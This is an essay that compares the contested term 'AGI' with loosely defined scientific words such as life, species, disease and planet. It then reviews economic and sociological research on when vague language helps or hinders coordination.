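Several words in biology and medicine have no agreed definition, including "species", "disease" and "life", which Goertzel compares to "AGI". Researchers have made great progress while arguing about these words, but they caused trouble when a government, a hospital or a space mission had to decide whether something fit one of them. The comparison supports using "AGI" only if people use it in the conditions in which the other words did no harm.

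### Life

In 1994 a committee advising NASA defined life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". According to Gizmodo's *Can These Seven Words Really Define All Life in the Universe*, the committee wanted a basic theory of life because a list of the usual features of living things might not apply to organisms on another planet.

The standard counterexample to defining life by Darwinian evolution is the mule, which is alive but sterile, and so cannot take part in evolution. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining ‘Life’*, argue that calling the mule a "living entity" while reserving "life" for the whole evolving system needs some justification other than saving the definition. They also mention a hypothesis that early cells had a metabolism, and could reproduce roughly, before any molecule could copy itself exactly. Such cells would not yet have evolved in Darwin's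 sense, but it would be odd to call them lifeless. Rival definitions also have counterexamples. Fire is hard to exclude if metabolism is enough for life, and definitions based on thermodynamics tend to include crystals.

Cleland and Chyba think these arguments will continue until biologists have a general theory of living things. You can define "bachelor" by working out what people mean by it, because people invented the category, but working out what people mean by "water" could not have revealed what water is. Before chemists knew about molecules, they could only list properties they noticed, such as being wet, having no taste and quenching thirst, and had no way to settle which of these mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* adds that alchemists classed nitric acid as a water, *aqua fortis*. Molecular theory showed that water is H₂O, whether ice, steam or liquid.

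Cleland and Chyba therefore recommend trying to make living things in the laboratory and looking for them on other planets before trying to define life. They accept that the theory may never come. If life is not a natural category, they say, its definition will always be a choice about language.

Machery (2011), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, argues that defining life is either impossible or pointless. It is impossible if "life" has its everyday meaning because, according to the main psychological theories, people don't classify things by checking strict conditions. They may instead compare things with typical examples. A definition would have to ignore many of people's judgments, and there would be many ways to choose which ones.

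If "life" is a scientific term, a definition may be possible, but Machery expects each discipline to produce a different one. An evolutionary definition suits chemists who make self-copying molecules, because they can watch whether the molecules evolve, but a Mars lander can't operate long enough to observe evolution. Researchers who study the origin of life want a lenient definition that covers very simple organisms. Programmers who say that their self-copying software is alive need a strict one, because passing an easy test would convince nobody. Combining the definitions doesn't help. If something had to meet all of them, perhaps only undisputed cases such as dogs and oak trees would qualify. If it had to meet only one, biologists would be admitting that "life" covers several different things.

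The main disagreement is about what biologists will discover. Cleland and Chyba think one theory might serve every discipline, as molecular theory did for water. Machery replies that there is rarely a single natural classification that suits every discipline. Dupré (2025), a philosopher of biology, also expects no definition, and points out that we can count storms without being able to say exactly where one begins. Machery's account fits current practice better, but it cannot rule out the kind of discovery Cleland and Chyba hope for.

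Scientists can look for life without agreeing on how to define it. NASA (2025) announced in September that its Perseverance rover had found a "potential biosignature" on Mars, meaning something that might have a biological origin but needs more study. Spots on a rock contained two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite. Microbes could have produced them, but so could chemical reactions without life. Scientists rate such findings on a scale with seven levels of confidence. They can disagree about how strong the evidence is without disagreeing about whether the word "life" applies, because almost everyone would accept that a Martian microbe had been alive.

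The results from the Viking landers, which looked for life on Mars in 1976, were harder to interpret. One experiment added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to the soil and detected radioactive gas, as if microbes had eaten the nutrients. The head of the biology team later wrote that, without the other experiments, scientists would almost certainly have taken this as evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists concluded that there was no life. The mission was designed to test for metabolism, but its result depended heavily on an instrument not designed to detect life. Cleland and Chyba report later work suggesting that this instrument could have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. The negative conclusion may still be right, since reactive chemicals in the soil could also have produced the gas.

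By the 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart and lungs going after the brain had stopped working, so doctors needed a criterion for death to know when they could end treatment or remove organs for transplant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicians chose a criterion rather than discovering one. They judged that irreversibility was what mattered and adopted the death of the whole brain.

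Even the boundary between life and death depends on where you are. A better theory of metabolism would not have settled the dispute over Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old girl whom doctors in California declared brain-dead in 2013. The authorities there issued a death certificate. Her family took her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to brain death, and she received a second death certificate there in 2018.

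### Species

Biologists have several workable definitions of "species", which classify organisms differently, partly because evolution keeps changing organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on species says that biologists have struggled to find traits that all members of a species share and no other organisms have. Many therefore define species by how organisms breed, what they descended from or how they live.

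| Concept | A species is… | Typical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | a group of populations that breed with one another but not with other groups | It does not apply to organisms that reproduce without sex, such as bacteria |
| Phylogenetic | the smallest group with a common ancestry that biologists can tell apart from others | Small but consistent differences can turn local populations into species |
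| Ecological | a lineage with its own niche, or way of living in its environment | It is hard to say where one niche ends and another begins |

Some kinds of oak are a well-known problem for defining species because they regularly interbreed but remain distinct in form and habitat. They look like one species under a strict biological concept and several under the ecological one.

*The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow et al., 2004) collected cases in which biologists had classified the same organisms in more than one way. Surveys that used a phylogenetic concept found 48% more species than those that used other concepts. Navarro-Sigüenza and Peterson (2004) reclassified the birds of Mexico, which has more than 1,000 species under the biological concept. They divided 135 of those species into 323 by using a concept close to the phylogenetic one, which increased the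 total by 188, or less than a fifth. The two concepts therefore agree on most Mexican birds but disagree greatly about a minority.

The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky has argued since 1992 that biologists should drop the general term "species". In his view, the different species concepts pick out different kinds of groups, all of them real, and nothing important unites them. Biologists could avoid confusion, without losing anything, by saying "biospecies", "phylospecies" or "ecospecies" instead.

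In *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism*, Brigandt agrees that there are several legitimate species concepts but wants to keep the general one. He calls "species" an investigative kind concept, roughly one that researchers use for something whose basis they are still trying to find. Biologists can see that living things come in fairly distinct groups, and they want to know why. Interbreeding, ancestry and ecology may each be part of the answer, and the general word lets biologists discuss them as answers to the same question. This is a good reason to keep "species" in biology, but biologists still have to choose one of the narrower concepts to count the bird species in Mexico.

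The choice matters most in conservation. Dividing a species leaves each new one with fewer members and usually a smaller range, and many more species then meet the criteria for being threatened, according to *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes*. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which publishes the main global list of threatened species, counts a species as vulnerable if it has fewer than 1,000 mature individuals. Suppose that a bird species has a stable population of 2,400 adults, and taxonomists divide it into three species of 800. All three new species are vulnerable by this rule, although the original was not and the number of birds has not changed. The paper also raises the question of whether the wish to protect animals is already influencing how taxonomists classify them.

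Odenbaugh, in *Threading the Needle*, points out that the US Endangered Species Act and Canada's Species at Risk Act presuppose that species is a real category. If Ereshefsky is right, these laws protect members of a category that does not exist. One possible response is to keep the word for practical reasons, whatever its theoretical faults. The US act already does something like this by defining "species" to include subspecies and, for vertebrates, distinct populations. Officials can therefore protect the grizzly bears of the lower 48 states without claiming that they differ in kind from those in Alaska. The definition covers what Congress wanted to protect, though it would be useless in a biology textbook.

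### Health and disease

The philosopher Christopher Boorse tried in the 1970s to define health without using values. He started with a reference class, an age group of one sex within a species. Biologists find out what each part of the body typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that class. A person is healthy if every part can make that contribution with at least typical efficiency, and a disease is an internal condition that reduces some ability below that level. Boorse also counted harm that the environment causes to nearly everyone as disease, since otherwise tooth decay would be healthy wherever most people had it.

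"Typical" has to include some range, and the lower limit is partly arbitrary. If the lowest 5% on each function count as abnormal, and 20 functions vary independently, the chance of being normal on all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two thirds of people would be abnormal on at least one. Real functions are not independent, so the true figure would differ. Boorse accepts that almost everyone has some defect, but many people would find that a strange use of "disease".

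Elselijn Kingma, another philosopher, objects to Boorse's reference classes, which group people by age and sex. She argues that biology alone does not justify using those groups and no others. A heavy drinker's liver, for example, may work as well as is typical for heavy drinkers. Heavy drinkers seem to be the wrong comparison group, but it is hard to explain why without assuming that their livers are unhealthy. Other critics say that a disease must be bad for the person who has it. A man who chooses to have a vasectomy loses a normal biological function, but he would not usually say that the operation gave him a disease.

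In a 1993 article, *Do We Need a Concept of Disease?*, Germund Hesslow concluded that medicine can do without one. A doctor deciding whether to treat somebody needs to know what the treatment will do, what its risks are and whether the patient wants it, and calling the condition a disease adds nothing to that decision. Doctors prescribe contraceptives, give vaccines and deliver babies, though these patients need not be ill, and they often leave a slow-growing prostate cancer untreated in a very old man. Hesslow applied the same reasoning to criminal responsibility, arguing that we should ask how a condition affected someone's control over their actions, whether or not it is a disease.

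In 2017 the main American heart associations lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. The share of American adults classified as having the condition rose from about 32% to 46%, but the share for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose by only about two percentage points, because treatment depended far more on a patient's overall risk than on the diagnosis. The new threshold was controversial, but doctors could debate it using evidence about strokes and heart attacks, without having to agree on what a disease is.

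Hesslow's argument is less convincing outside the clinic. In 2013 the American Medical Association voted to recognize obesity as a disease, against the advice of its own scientific council, which said the question was hard to settle without an agreed definition of disease. Supporters hoped the label would reduce stigma and persuade insurers to pay for treatment. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders. The listing had lent medical authority to discrimination and attempts at a "cure". In both disputes people knew what the condition was and fought over the label because of how others would use it.

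### The vote on "planet"

Astronomers settled the meaning of "planet" by voting. Its meaning had changed before. The Sun and the Moon counted as planets until the Renaissance, and the astronomers who discovered asteroids in the early 1800s initially called them planets. From 1992, astronomers found many objects similar to Pluto, and in 2005 they announced one, now named Eris, that seemed to be larger than Pluto. The International Astronomical Union, which approves the names of objects in space, had different procedures for naming planets and smaller bodies, so it had to decide whether Eris was a planet.

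In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union's assembly in Prague decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighborhood around its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other objects, so it became a dwarf planet. A draft from the previous week would instead have given the Solar System 12 planets, including Eris and Pluto's largest moon. Only about 400 of the union's roughly 9,000 members took part in the final vote.

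The boundary had a physical basis, however. The astronomer Steven Soter compared the mass of each body with the combined mass of everything else in its orbital zone. Mars had the lowest ratio of the eight planets, at about 5,100, while the asteroid Ceres had 0.33 and Pluto about 0.08. No known body in the Solar System had a ratio between those of Ceres and Mars, so astronomers could put the line almost anywhere in that gap and get the same eight planets.

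The vote did not end the disagreement. Many planetary geologists still call Pluto a planet, and some include large moons, because they care about what a round world is made of, not what shares its orbit. The definition also doesn't cover planets around other stars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the outcome as dividing planets into typical and dwarf ones, but the assembly rejected a resolution that would have made dwarf planets a type of planet, so officially they are not planets. Scientists can tolerate this disagreement because it affects little beyond names, textbooks and some people's attachment to Pluto.

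### When a loose word does no harm

Scientists seem to tolerate loosely defined words until they cause trouble. Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, discuss Rose Novick's view that many concepts have several meanings because scientists extended them to new cases before knowing how well they would fit. On this view, the extra meanings need not be useful. They persist because people are good at working out from context which one a speaker intends, and removing them would be more trouble than it is worth.

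Biologists did clarify the word "homology", which normally refers to features that organisms inherited from a common ancestor, such as the bones in a human arm and a bat's wing. Some researchers also used it for genes with similar sequences. But similar genes do not always have a common ancestor, so the two uses could lead to different conclusions about evolution. The field eventually kept the word for shared ancestry and stopped using it for mere similarity.

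Vague terms seem to do the least harm when people agree on clear examples. Biologists who disagree about whether viruses are alive still agree that bacteria are. Doctors likewise agree that pneumonia is a disease, even if they disagree about obesity. Machery expects any scientific definition of life to include dogs and birds and exclude rocks and cars. Such shared examples let researchers with different definitions tell that they are discussing roughly the same thing. Gouvêa and Brigandt add that examples of good research also unite a field, because they show people what kind of work the concept is for.

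More exact terms also help in everyday work. A doctor can measure blood pressure, and a biologist can test whether two populations interbreed. Such terms protect people from the vagueness of "health" and "species", but only if people use them. The 48% figure would not mislead anyone who always said which kind of species they were counting.

Finally, few decisions should depend on the general word. Whether a decision depends on it explains much of the difference between Perseverance, whose scientists could report how confident they were, and a hospital, which must decide whether a patient is dead. It also explains why "species" causes more trouble in conservation than in the study of evolution. When a decision cannot wait, people usually choose a boundary for that purpose, as Congress did for endangered animals and doctors did for death. Such a boundary can be useful even if it is wrong for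 some other purposes.

### How AGI compares

"AGI" doesn't have the clear examples that "life" has. Deep Blue is a clear case of an AI that is not general, but no machine is an undisputed AGI. Humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and they aren't artificial. Nearly every person has a body, learns from experience, remembers last week and has goals, so we cannot tell from people which of these general intelligence requires. Other animals vary more than people do, but few people would treat a crow or an octopus as a clear case of general intelligence.

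Biologists have a milder form of this problem. All known life descends from a common ancestor, so some features that all organisms share may be accidents of history. But biologists can at least compare bacteria, mushrooms and whales, and see that life does not require a brain, legs or sunlight. AI could eventually provide the same kind of variety for intelligence. GPT-6 Astra already does so only if it counts as an example of general intelligence, which people dispute.

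AI researchers can compare systems on exact measures without deciding whether any of them is an AGI, much as a doctor can treat high blood pressure without a theory of disease. They can report the share of freelance projects that a system completes, how many actions it needs to master a new game, or how it scores on each of ten mental abilities. These measurements are less dependable than a doctor's, though. Decades of studies connect blood pressure with strokes, but a high benchmark score is a much weaker guide to how a system will perform in a job, as Hong found at Epoch AI.

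Developers can also train their systems to do well on a particular test, so a definition of AGI that relies on a fixed set of tasks may become a worse guide to general ability once developers start aiming at it. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency is partly an attempt to avoid this problem. Biologists rarely face it, because organisms do not change in response to a new definition of species, and a definition can therefore stay in use for decades.

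Only some decisions depend on what "AGI" means. Researchers who study memory in language models can ignore the term, but OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI depends on it. One solution is to write a separate definition for the decision at hand, as the Endangered Species Act does for species. This works fairly well because officials know what they want to protect. To do the same for AGI, a company or government would first have to know what it wanted to protect, prevent or reward.

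Cleland and Chyba's advice to wait for a theory applies to some definitions of AGI but not others. If general intelligence is like water, a theory of how minds learn could show what all generally intelligent systems have in common, and today's lists of abilities would look like descriptions of water as "wet" and "tasteless". But general intelligence may be more like jade, a single name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Human and machine intelligence could produce much of the same behavior in different ways. OpenAI's definition is closer to that of "bachelor", which is set by convention, because what counts as economically valuable work depends on what people will pay for. A discovery about minds might help predict when a machine will meet OpenAI's definition, but it could not show that the definition was wrong.

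AI companies have a stake in what counts as AGI, but people in the other disputes have stakes too. Conservationists may want more species, patients may want a diagnosis that their insurer recognizes, and programmers may want their software to be alive. AGI is unusual because a single company may build the system, choose the definition, run the tests and profit from the announcement. Outsiders can test a model only after the company releases it, whereas any astronomer with a good enough telescope could observe Pluto.

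A vote like the one in Prague would be difficult for AGI. No organization has the authority over the term that the International Astronomical Union had over names in space, and governments and investors would have more to lose from the result than stargazers did. There is also no obvious gap between systems where a line could be drawn. Scores are rising quickly and new models arrive every few months, so almost any threshold would soon have one system just below it and another just above, and their developers would have strong reason to dispute the difference.

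## How a vague term helps or hinders coordination

Biologists manage well with a loose definition of "species", but they might do even better with a precise one. If "AGI" is worth keeping as it is, its vagueness should either be useful or not be worth the trouble of removing. Economists and philosophers have studied when vague words help people coordinate their actions, and the best-known result counts against vagueness.

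### Lipman's puzzle

In *Why is Language Vague?* (2025, first written in 1999), the economist Barton Lipman asks why people use a vague word like "tall" when they could agree that it means over six feet two. His full abstract is "I don't know." In his model, a speaker knows some fact and chooses a word, and a listener acts on that word. Both want the same outcome, and neither loses anything by talking. A precise word applies to a definite set of cases. Lipman treats a word as vague if the speaker sometimes uses it for a case and sometimes uses a different word for the same case, as people do with a man of middling height. He proved that the best precise language always does at least as well as any vague one, and usually better.

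Suppose an AI system's capability is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker knows the number but can only say "limited" or "general". The listener then guesses the number, and the loss to both is the square of the error. The best guess is the average of the capabilities that the word might describe. If the speaker says "general" for everything above 0.5 and "limited" for everything below, the listener guesses 0.75 or 0.25, and the average loss is 0.0208. If the speaker instead picks a word at random for anything between 0.4 and 0.6, the guesses become 0.74 and 0.26, and the average loss rises by nearly a quarter, to 0.0257.

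A speaker who chooses between the two words at random will often choose the worse one. For a system at 0.45, "limited" leads the listener to guess 0.26, an error of 0.19, while "general" leads to a guess of 0.74, an error of 0.29. Always choosing the better word means using "limited" below 0.5 and "general" above it, which reduces the loss to 0.0209, and to 0.0208 once the listener adjusts to the new usage. The same argument works for any number of words, so a shortage of words can't explain why people use them vaguely.

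In Lipman's own example, your friend has to find a stranger, Mr. X, at an airport, and you have two words to describe his height. Your friend can rank the three people waiting by height but can't measure them. The best plan is to use one word if Mr. X is shorter than the median and the other if he is taller. Your friend then approaches the shortest or the tallest person accordingly, and finds Mr. X about 58% of the time. The two of you could also settle into a worse habit, in which one word means "middling" and the other means "very short or very tall". When you use the second word, your friend has to guess between the shortest and the tallest person, and the overall success rate falls to about 43%.

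Lipman took the proof as a sign that the standard model leaves something out, not that people should stop speaking vaguely. He thought it far-fetched that every society had tolerated an inefficient language for thousands of years. He also showed that some obvious explanations for vagueness do not work. A vague word can adapt to its context, but so can a precise one, because people could set one exact height for a tall baby and another for a tall basketball player. Similarly, "AGI" could have one exact meaning in a benchmark and another in a contract. Speakers are often unsure of the facts, but they could have precise words for how unsure they are.

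In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) object that Lipman defines vagueness wrongly. A square is both a rectangle and a rhombus. Someone who calls squares "rectangles" on some days and "rhombuses" on others uses the words inconsistently, but both words have exact definitions. They say "tall" is vague because its meaning leaves the boundary open.

A vague word can be more useful than a precise one. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Optimality of Vagueness* that words such as "around" accurately convey a speaker's uncertainty. If you say that around 20 people came to a party, I learn that 20 is your best guess and that 19 is more likely than 12. I would not learn that from "between 10 and 30". Lipman finds this natural, but replies that it works only if stating one's probabilities directly is difficult or laborious. It usually is, so his reply does little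 to weaken the theory as an account of how people talk. The theory gives less support to the vagueness of "AGI". Someone who says "something like AGI by around 2030" expresses uncertainty about the date quite well, but a listener can't tell whether the speaker is also unsure what will arrive or has a definite idea and hasn't shared it.

### Learning and the cost of agreement

Vague words may persist because people can learn them quickly. In *The Evolution of Vagueness*, O'Connor (2013) simulated pairs of players who begin without a shared language. In each round, one player sees one of many possible states, such as a temperature, and sends a signal. The other then chooses an action. The better the action fits the state, the more both players earn and the more likely they are to repeat what they did. Some players repeat a success only in the same state, while others generalize, as people and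 animals do, and become more likely to use the same signal in similar states.

Players who generalize can't develop a sharp boundary between two signals, because every success near the boundary makes them more likely to use the same signal on the other side. But they learn much faster than players who treat every state separately. In a game with 1,000 states and four signals, they reached 89% of the best possible payoff after a million rounds, compared with 41% for the others. The advantage shrank or disappeared when players had fewer states to learn or more time to learn them. O'Connor does not dispute Lipman's proof. She treats vagueness itself as a disadvantage that people accept in return for learning a usable language sooner.

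Imperfect perception has a similar effect. *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games* (Franke and Correia, 2016) models people who copy one another's use of words but sometimes mistake one state for a similar one. *Towards an ecology of vagueness* (Correia and Franke) reports that a certain amount of confusion helped simulated populations settle on a language faster and more often. Languages that developed in separate runs were also more alike, and their speakers understood one another better.

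They also describe two 2011 models by Franke, Gerhard Jäger and Robert van Rooij. In one, people make small mistakes when they work out which word would be best, so each person's usage is vague. In the other, people remember only their last few conversations and choose the best word in light of those. Each person then draws a sharp line, but in a slightly different place because they remember different conversations, so usage is vague only across the population. Correia and Franke consider this a weakness, since individuals are also unsure whom to call tall.

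Hendrycks and colleagues set a definite threshold for "AGI", and so do Marcus and Brundage, but the thresholds differ. Much of the apparent vagueness in public use of the term is therefore ambiguity. A listener who assumes the wrong definition may be worse off than one who knows the term is vague, and the example with capabilities from 0 to 1 shows by how much.

| How the two people use "limited" and "general" | Average loss |
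|---|---|
| They have no words, and the listener always guesses 0.5 | 0.0833 |
| Both put the line at 0.5 | 0.0208 |
| The speaker chooses at random between 0.4 and 0.6, and the listener knows this | 0.0257 |
| The speaker puts the line at 0.6, but the listener thinks it is at 0.5 | 0.0258 |
| The speaker puts the line at 0.7, but the listener thinks it is at 0.5 | 0.0408 |

A hidden disagreement of 0.1 does about as much harm as the vague zone, and the harm grows with the square of the disagreement, so a disagreement of 0.2 does four times as much. A precise definition of "AGI" therefore helps only if listeners know which definition the speaker is using. If every laboratory publishes its own definition and the public hears only the word, people may be worse off than they would be with an openly vague term.

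Agreement also takes effort. In the example, replacing the vague code with a shared line at 0.5 saves 0.0049 per conversation. If the effort of agreeing equaled the loss from one conversation with no words at all, it would take 17 conversations to make up for it. That would be worthwhile for researchers who compare systems every week, but not for people who mention AGI twice a year. Getting rival companies to agree would be much harder, because each would want a definition that favored its own products.

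People can sometimes use a vague term without confusion because the context makes its meaning clear. *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes* (O'Connor 2015) describes Carlos Santana's result that ambiguous signals can outperform precise ones when signals are costly and the receiver can observe the context, because one signal can then convey different things in different contexts. People at a workshop on the ARC tests don't need to ask what "AGI" means, but newspaper readers lack the context that makes it clear.

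Vague terms also leave room for situations that nobody has imagined. Lipman mentions contracts that require someone to take "appropriate care", because the parties can't list everything that might go wrong. He adds that economists have no satisfactory model of how this works. Still, being unable to foresee every case is a sensible reason for the founders of a research field to avoid a strict definition. If AI researchers in 2002 had defined AGI as passing a typed conversation test, they would have committed to a standard that many of them would now reject.

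### When speaker and listener want different things

Companies that build AI do not always want the same thing as the people who listen to them. *Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) defines a language as vague if listeners sometimes interpret the same message differently, and shows that such a language can help when interests conflict.

In a simple example, a company has an AI system whose quality is either 0 (bad) or 1 (good). An investor wants to invest an amount equal to the quality, and the company always wants 0.6 more than that. Three quarters of systems are good. If messages are perfectly clear and the investor believes them, a company with a bad system gets 0 by being honest or 1 by lying. It wants 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so it lies. The investor expects this, ignores what companies say and always invests 0.75, the average quality.

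Now suppose that messages sometimes come across as better or worse than the company intended. The investor can't be sure what a glowing message meant, so they react more cautiously. A company with a bad system no longer has to choose between an investment of 0 and an investment of 1. It can send a somewhat less glowing message than a company with a good system would, and expect an investment closer to the 0.6 it wants. The investor then learns something from the message, and both sides can be better off than when messages were clear but the investor didn't believe them.

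Blume and Board also found that speakers often choose to be vaguer than the language forces them to be. In the stable outcomes of their model, speakers become vaguer as their interests diverge from the listener's. So although a vague language can make communication possible, a vague statement from someone with a lot to gain may not reflect honest uncertainty. A company that says AGI is close without defining it may be unsure what it means by the term, or may prefer to keep investors in doubt. O'Connor points out that conflict can't fully explain vague language, since people speak just as vaguely to their friends.

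### Experiments with vague messages

Two laboratory experiments tested whether people do better when they can hold back detail. In *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2011), pairs of players decided whether to contribute to a joint project. Only one player, the leader, knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. The leader chose first, and the follower saw that choice before deciding. When the value was intermediate, each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did. But if only the leader contributed, the follower earned 100 and the leader earned 30. Leaders therefore had a reason to hide an intermediate value, even though both players did better when both contributed than when neither did.

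The 96 participants, at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, played 21 rounds each. Some leaders could not send a message, some had to name a single value, true or false, and some could name any combination of values or send a blank message. Serra-Garcia and colleagues found that when the true value was intermediate, leaders who had to name one value lied in more than 70% of rounds, usually by calling it high. Leaders who could be vague lied less often. The share of intermediate rounds in which leaders contributed and falsely reported a high value fell from 43% to 18%, and many leaders said "intermediate or high" or sent a blank message instead.

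Leaders usually said so when the value was high, so a vague message was a sign that the value was intermediate. Followers mostly missed this. When a leader contributed and said "intermediate or high", 71% of followers contributed too, although they would have earned more on average by refusing. The players together earned 86% to 88% of the maximum in all three groups, so vagueness spared leaders some lies without noticeably changing what the pairs earned. Vagueness worked because the followers were a little naive. A more suspicious listener would ask why someone who could make a strong, specific claim had made a weak, general one, and could ask the same about an announcement of AGI.

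*Ignorance Is Bliss* (Agranov and Schotter, 2012) reports an experiment in which withholding information made people better off. Pairs of players tried to meet in New York without talking to each other. Each player chose either the Empire State Building, which was the obvious choice, or the less famous AXA building, and they earned nothing if they chose differently. A number, *x*, determined how much each player earned at each building. When *x* was 2, both earned 9 wherever they met. When it was 1, one player earned 5 and the other 8 at the Empire State Building, and these amounts were reversed at the AXA building. When it was 3, the amounts were 13 and 10 instead of 5 and 8.

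Agranov and Schotter had a computer announce the exact value of *x* in some rounds. Players met at the Empire State Building 81% of the time when the payoffs were equal, but only 33% or 41% of the time when they were unequal. In other rounds the computer announced only that *x* was 1, 2 or 3, which made the expected payoffs equal. Players then met there 69% of the time, rising to 78% in the last five rounds. They did slightly less well when the computer announced "*x* is low", because they first had to learn what "low" meant. The advantage disappeared in a version where the expected payoffs were slightly unequal, so withholding the exact value helped only because it hid who would get the better deal.

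Both experiments are better evidence about withholding detail than about vagueness as philosophers understand it, which involves borderline cases. The messages "*x* is 1, 2 or 3" and "intermediate or high" leave something out but are exact, and even "low" became exact once players had worked out the computer's rule. Withholding detail is also part of what a broad label does, so people can agree that they are "working on AGI" without saying whose approach should be funded.

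### Loose concepts that bring researchers together

Sociologists and historians of science have found similar benefits outside the laboratory. In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer published a study of the early decades of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how environments affect evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Amateur collectors took part because they loved the outdoors, and trappers because they wanted to be paid. These people never agreed on a common purpose, but they cooperated for years.

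Star and Griesemer attributed this partly to what they called boundary objects, which several groups share but each uses in its own way. A boundary object has to be loose enough to suit every group and stable enough for them all to recognize it as the same thing. For example, the collectors' and biologists' maps of California had the same outline, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites while the biologists' showed ecological zones. Grinnell also gave collectors strict instructions for preserving specimens and recording where they had found them, because the specimens would otherwise have been of little use to biologists.

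Ideas can work the same way. Ilana Löwy wrote in 1992 about "the strength of loose concepts" in immunology, where scientists described the immune system as telling "self" from "non-self". The distinction was never very exact, but it gave laboratory scientists and doctors a common subject. A surgeon could connect it with the rejection of a transplanted kidney, and a biologist with the way immune cells develop. Both could do precise work without first agreeing on what "self" meant.

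Arie Rip and Jan-Peter Voss (2013) studied umbrella terms such as "nanotechnology", which connect varied research with a promise that appeals to governments and the public. Chemists, physicists and materials scientists could all apply for nanotechnology funding, even if they had little in common beyond working with very small things. In return, funders expected the research to produce something useful. A term that starts as a convenient label can therefore end up influencing what researchers do.

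Researchers with very different projects gathered under the name "AGI" in the 2000s. The book for which Legg suggested the name included Pei Wang's work on a reasoning system that has to cope with too little knowledge and time, Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and a chapter by Hugo de Garis on building artificial brains. The projects had different methods and arguably different goals, but the researchers agreed that AI had become too narrow, and the shared name gave them a reason to read one another's papers and attend the same conferences. A strict definition would probably have excluded some of them.

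This is decent evidence that a vague term can bring a field together, but not that it made the field successful. "Human-level AI" was already in use and might have served nearly as well. The large language models that now come closest to AGI draw more on mainstream neural network research than on most of the projects in that book. The term may have mattered more as the name of an ambition, which Legg took to DeepMind and OpenAI later put in its Charter.

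The AGI community had a loose shared idea but, unlike Berkeley's museum, few shared procedures. Collectors could disagree with Grinnell about the purpose of a specimen and still work together because they all labeled it the same way. AI researchers had no common tests for general intelligence in the 2000s, and now they have many but disagree about which ones matter. The lack of agreed tests was a minor inconvenience as long as nobody had built anything close to an AGI.

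### The argument from distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the term "AGI" is no longer useful. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud", meaning a collection of related ideas with no single point at the center. Toner considers other fuzzy concepts useful, including love, justice and life. Such concepts work if they point the listener in roughly the right direction.

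In the early 2000s, the term "AGI" helped people coordinate despite its vagueness. The narrow AI systems of the time, such as spam filters, were so far from meeting any definition of AGI that the differences between definitions hardly mattered. People also had some reason to think the differences would never matter. If AI had improved smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

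AI capabilities have developed unevenly, so today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was still at least a decade away. One person may use the word for a chatbot with access to tools, another for an AI that could run civilization without humans, and a third for a conscious machine that works like a brain. If all three think they are discussing the same thing, they are under what some critics call an "illusion of consensus". Toner thinks "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier systems were not. She would replace the term with more specific milestones.

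In June 2026 Irving made a comparison with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, that suits Toner's argument well. If you are leaving New York, "the Bay Area" is a specific enough destination. You can drive for days before it matters whether you are going to Oakland or San Jose, but you need an address by the time you reach the bay.

The problem grows quickly as we get closer to AGI, even if the competing definitions stay the same. Two definitions can be compared to towns on opposite sides of a straight road, each one mile from it. Ten miles from the point on the road between them, the directions to the two towns differ by only about 11 degrees. One mile away, they differ by 90 degrees, and at the point itself, the towns are in opposite directions.

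The earlier example with two words leads to the same conclusion. If the speaker draws the line at 0.7 and the listener draws it at 0.5, they misunderstand each other only about systems between 0.5 and 0.7. While every real system is at 0.1, they agree about all of them and may never find out that their definitions differ. The difference causes problems only when somebody builds a system in that range, such as one at 0.6.

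### Was the concept always incoherent?

A critic could say that the term was always unclear, and that this was just harder to see when AGI seemed far off. This is partly right, because AI progress did not create the disagreement over definitions. Gubrud's definition already conflicted with the one in Pennachin and Goertzel's book, which, as Toner quotes it, required a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions".

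A concept can be coherent even if people define it differently. It is incoherent if nothing could satisfy it, or if it gives no guidance even about clear cases. People who disagreed about the definition of AGI in the 2000s still agreed that Deep Blue and spam filters were not AGI. They could also mostly agree on what would count as progress, such as a single system that could handle many unrelated problems without a programmer rebuilding it for each one. That was enough agreement to choose a research direction, which was most of what they wanted the term for.

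The argument from distance works only if progress toward one definition is also progress toward the others, at least from far away. Otherwise the definitions would share no common direction. The evidence that they do is fairly good for definitions that concern what a machine can do. The systems of 2026 are closer than those of 2002 to nearly all of these, whether they are about conversation, paid work or learning unfamiliar games, and models' scores on different tests tend to rise together. The evidence is much weaker for definitions that require feelings or consciousness. Nobody knows whether better performance brings a machine closer to either, so anyone who meant a conscious machine by "AGI" may have been heading in a different direction from the start.

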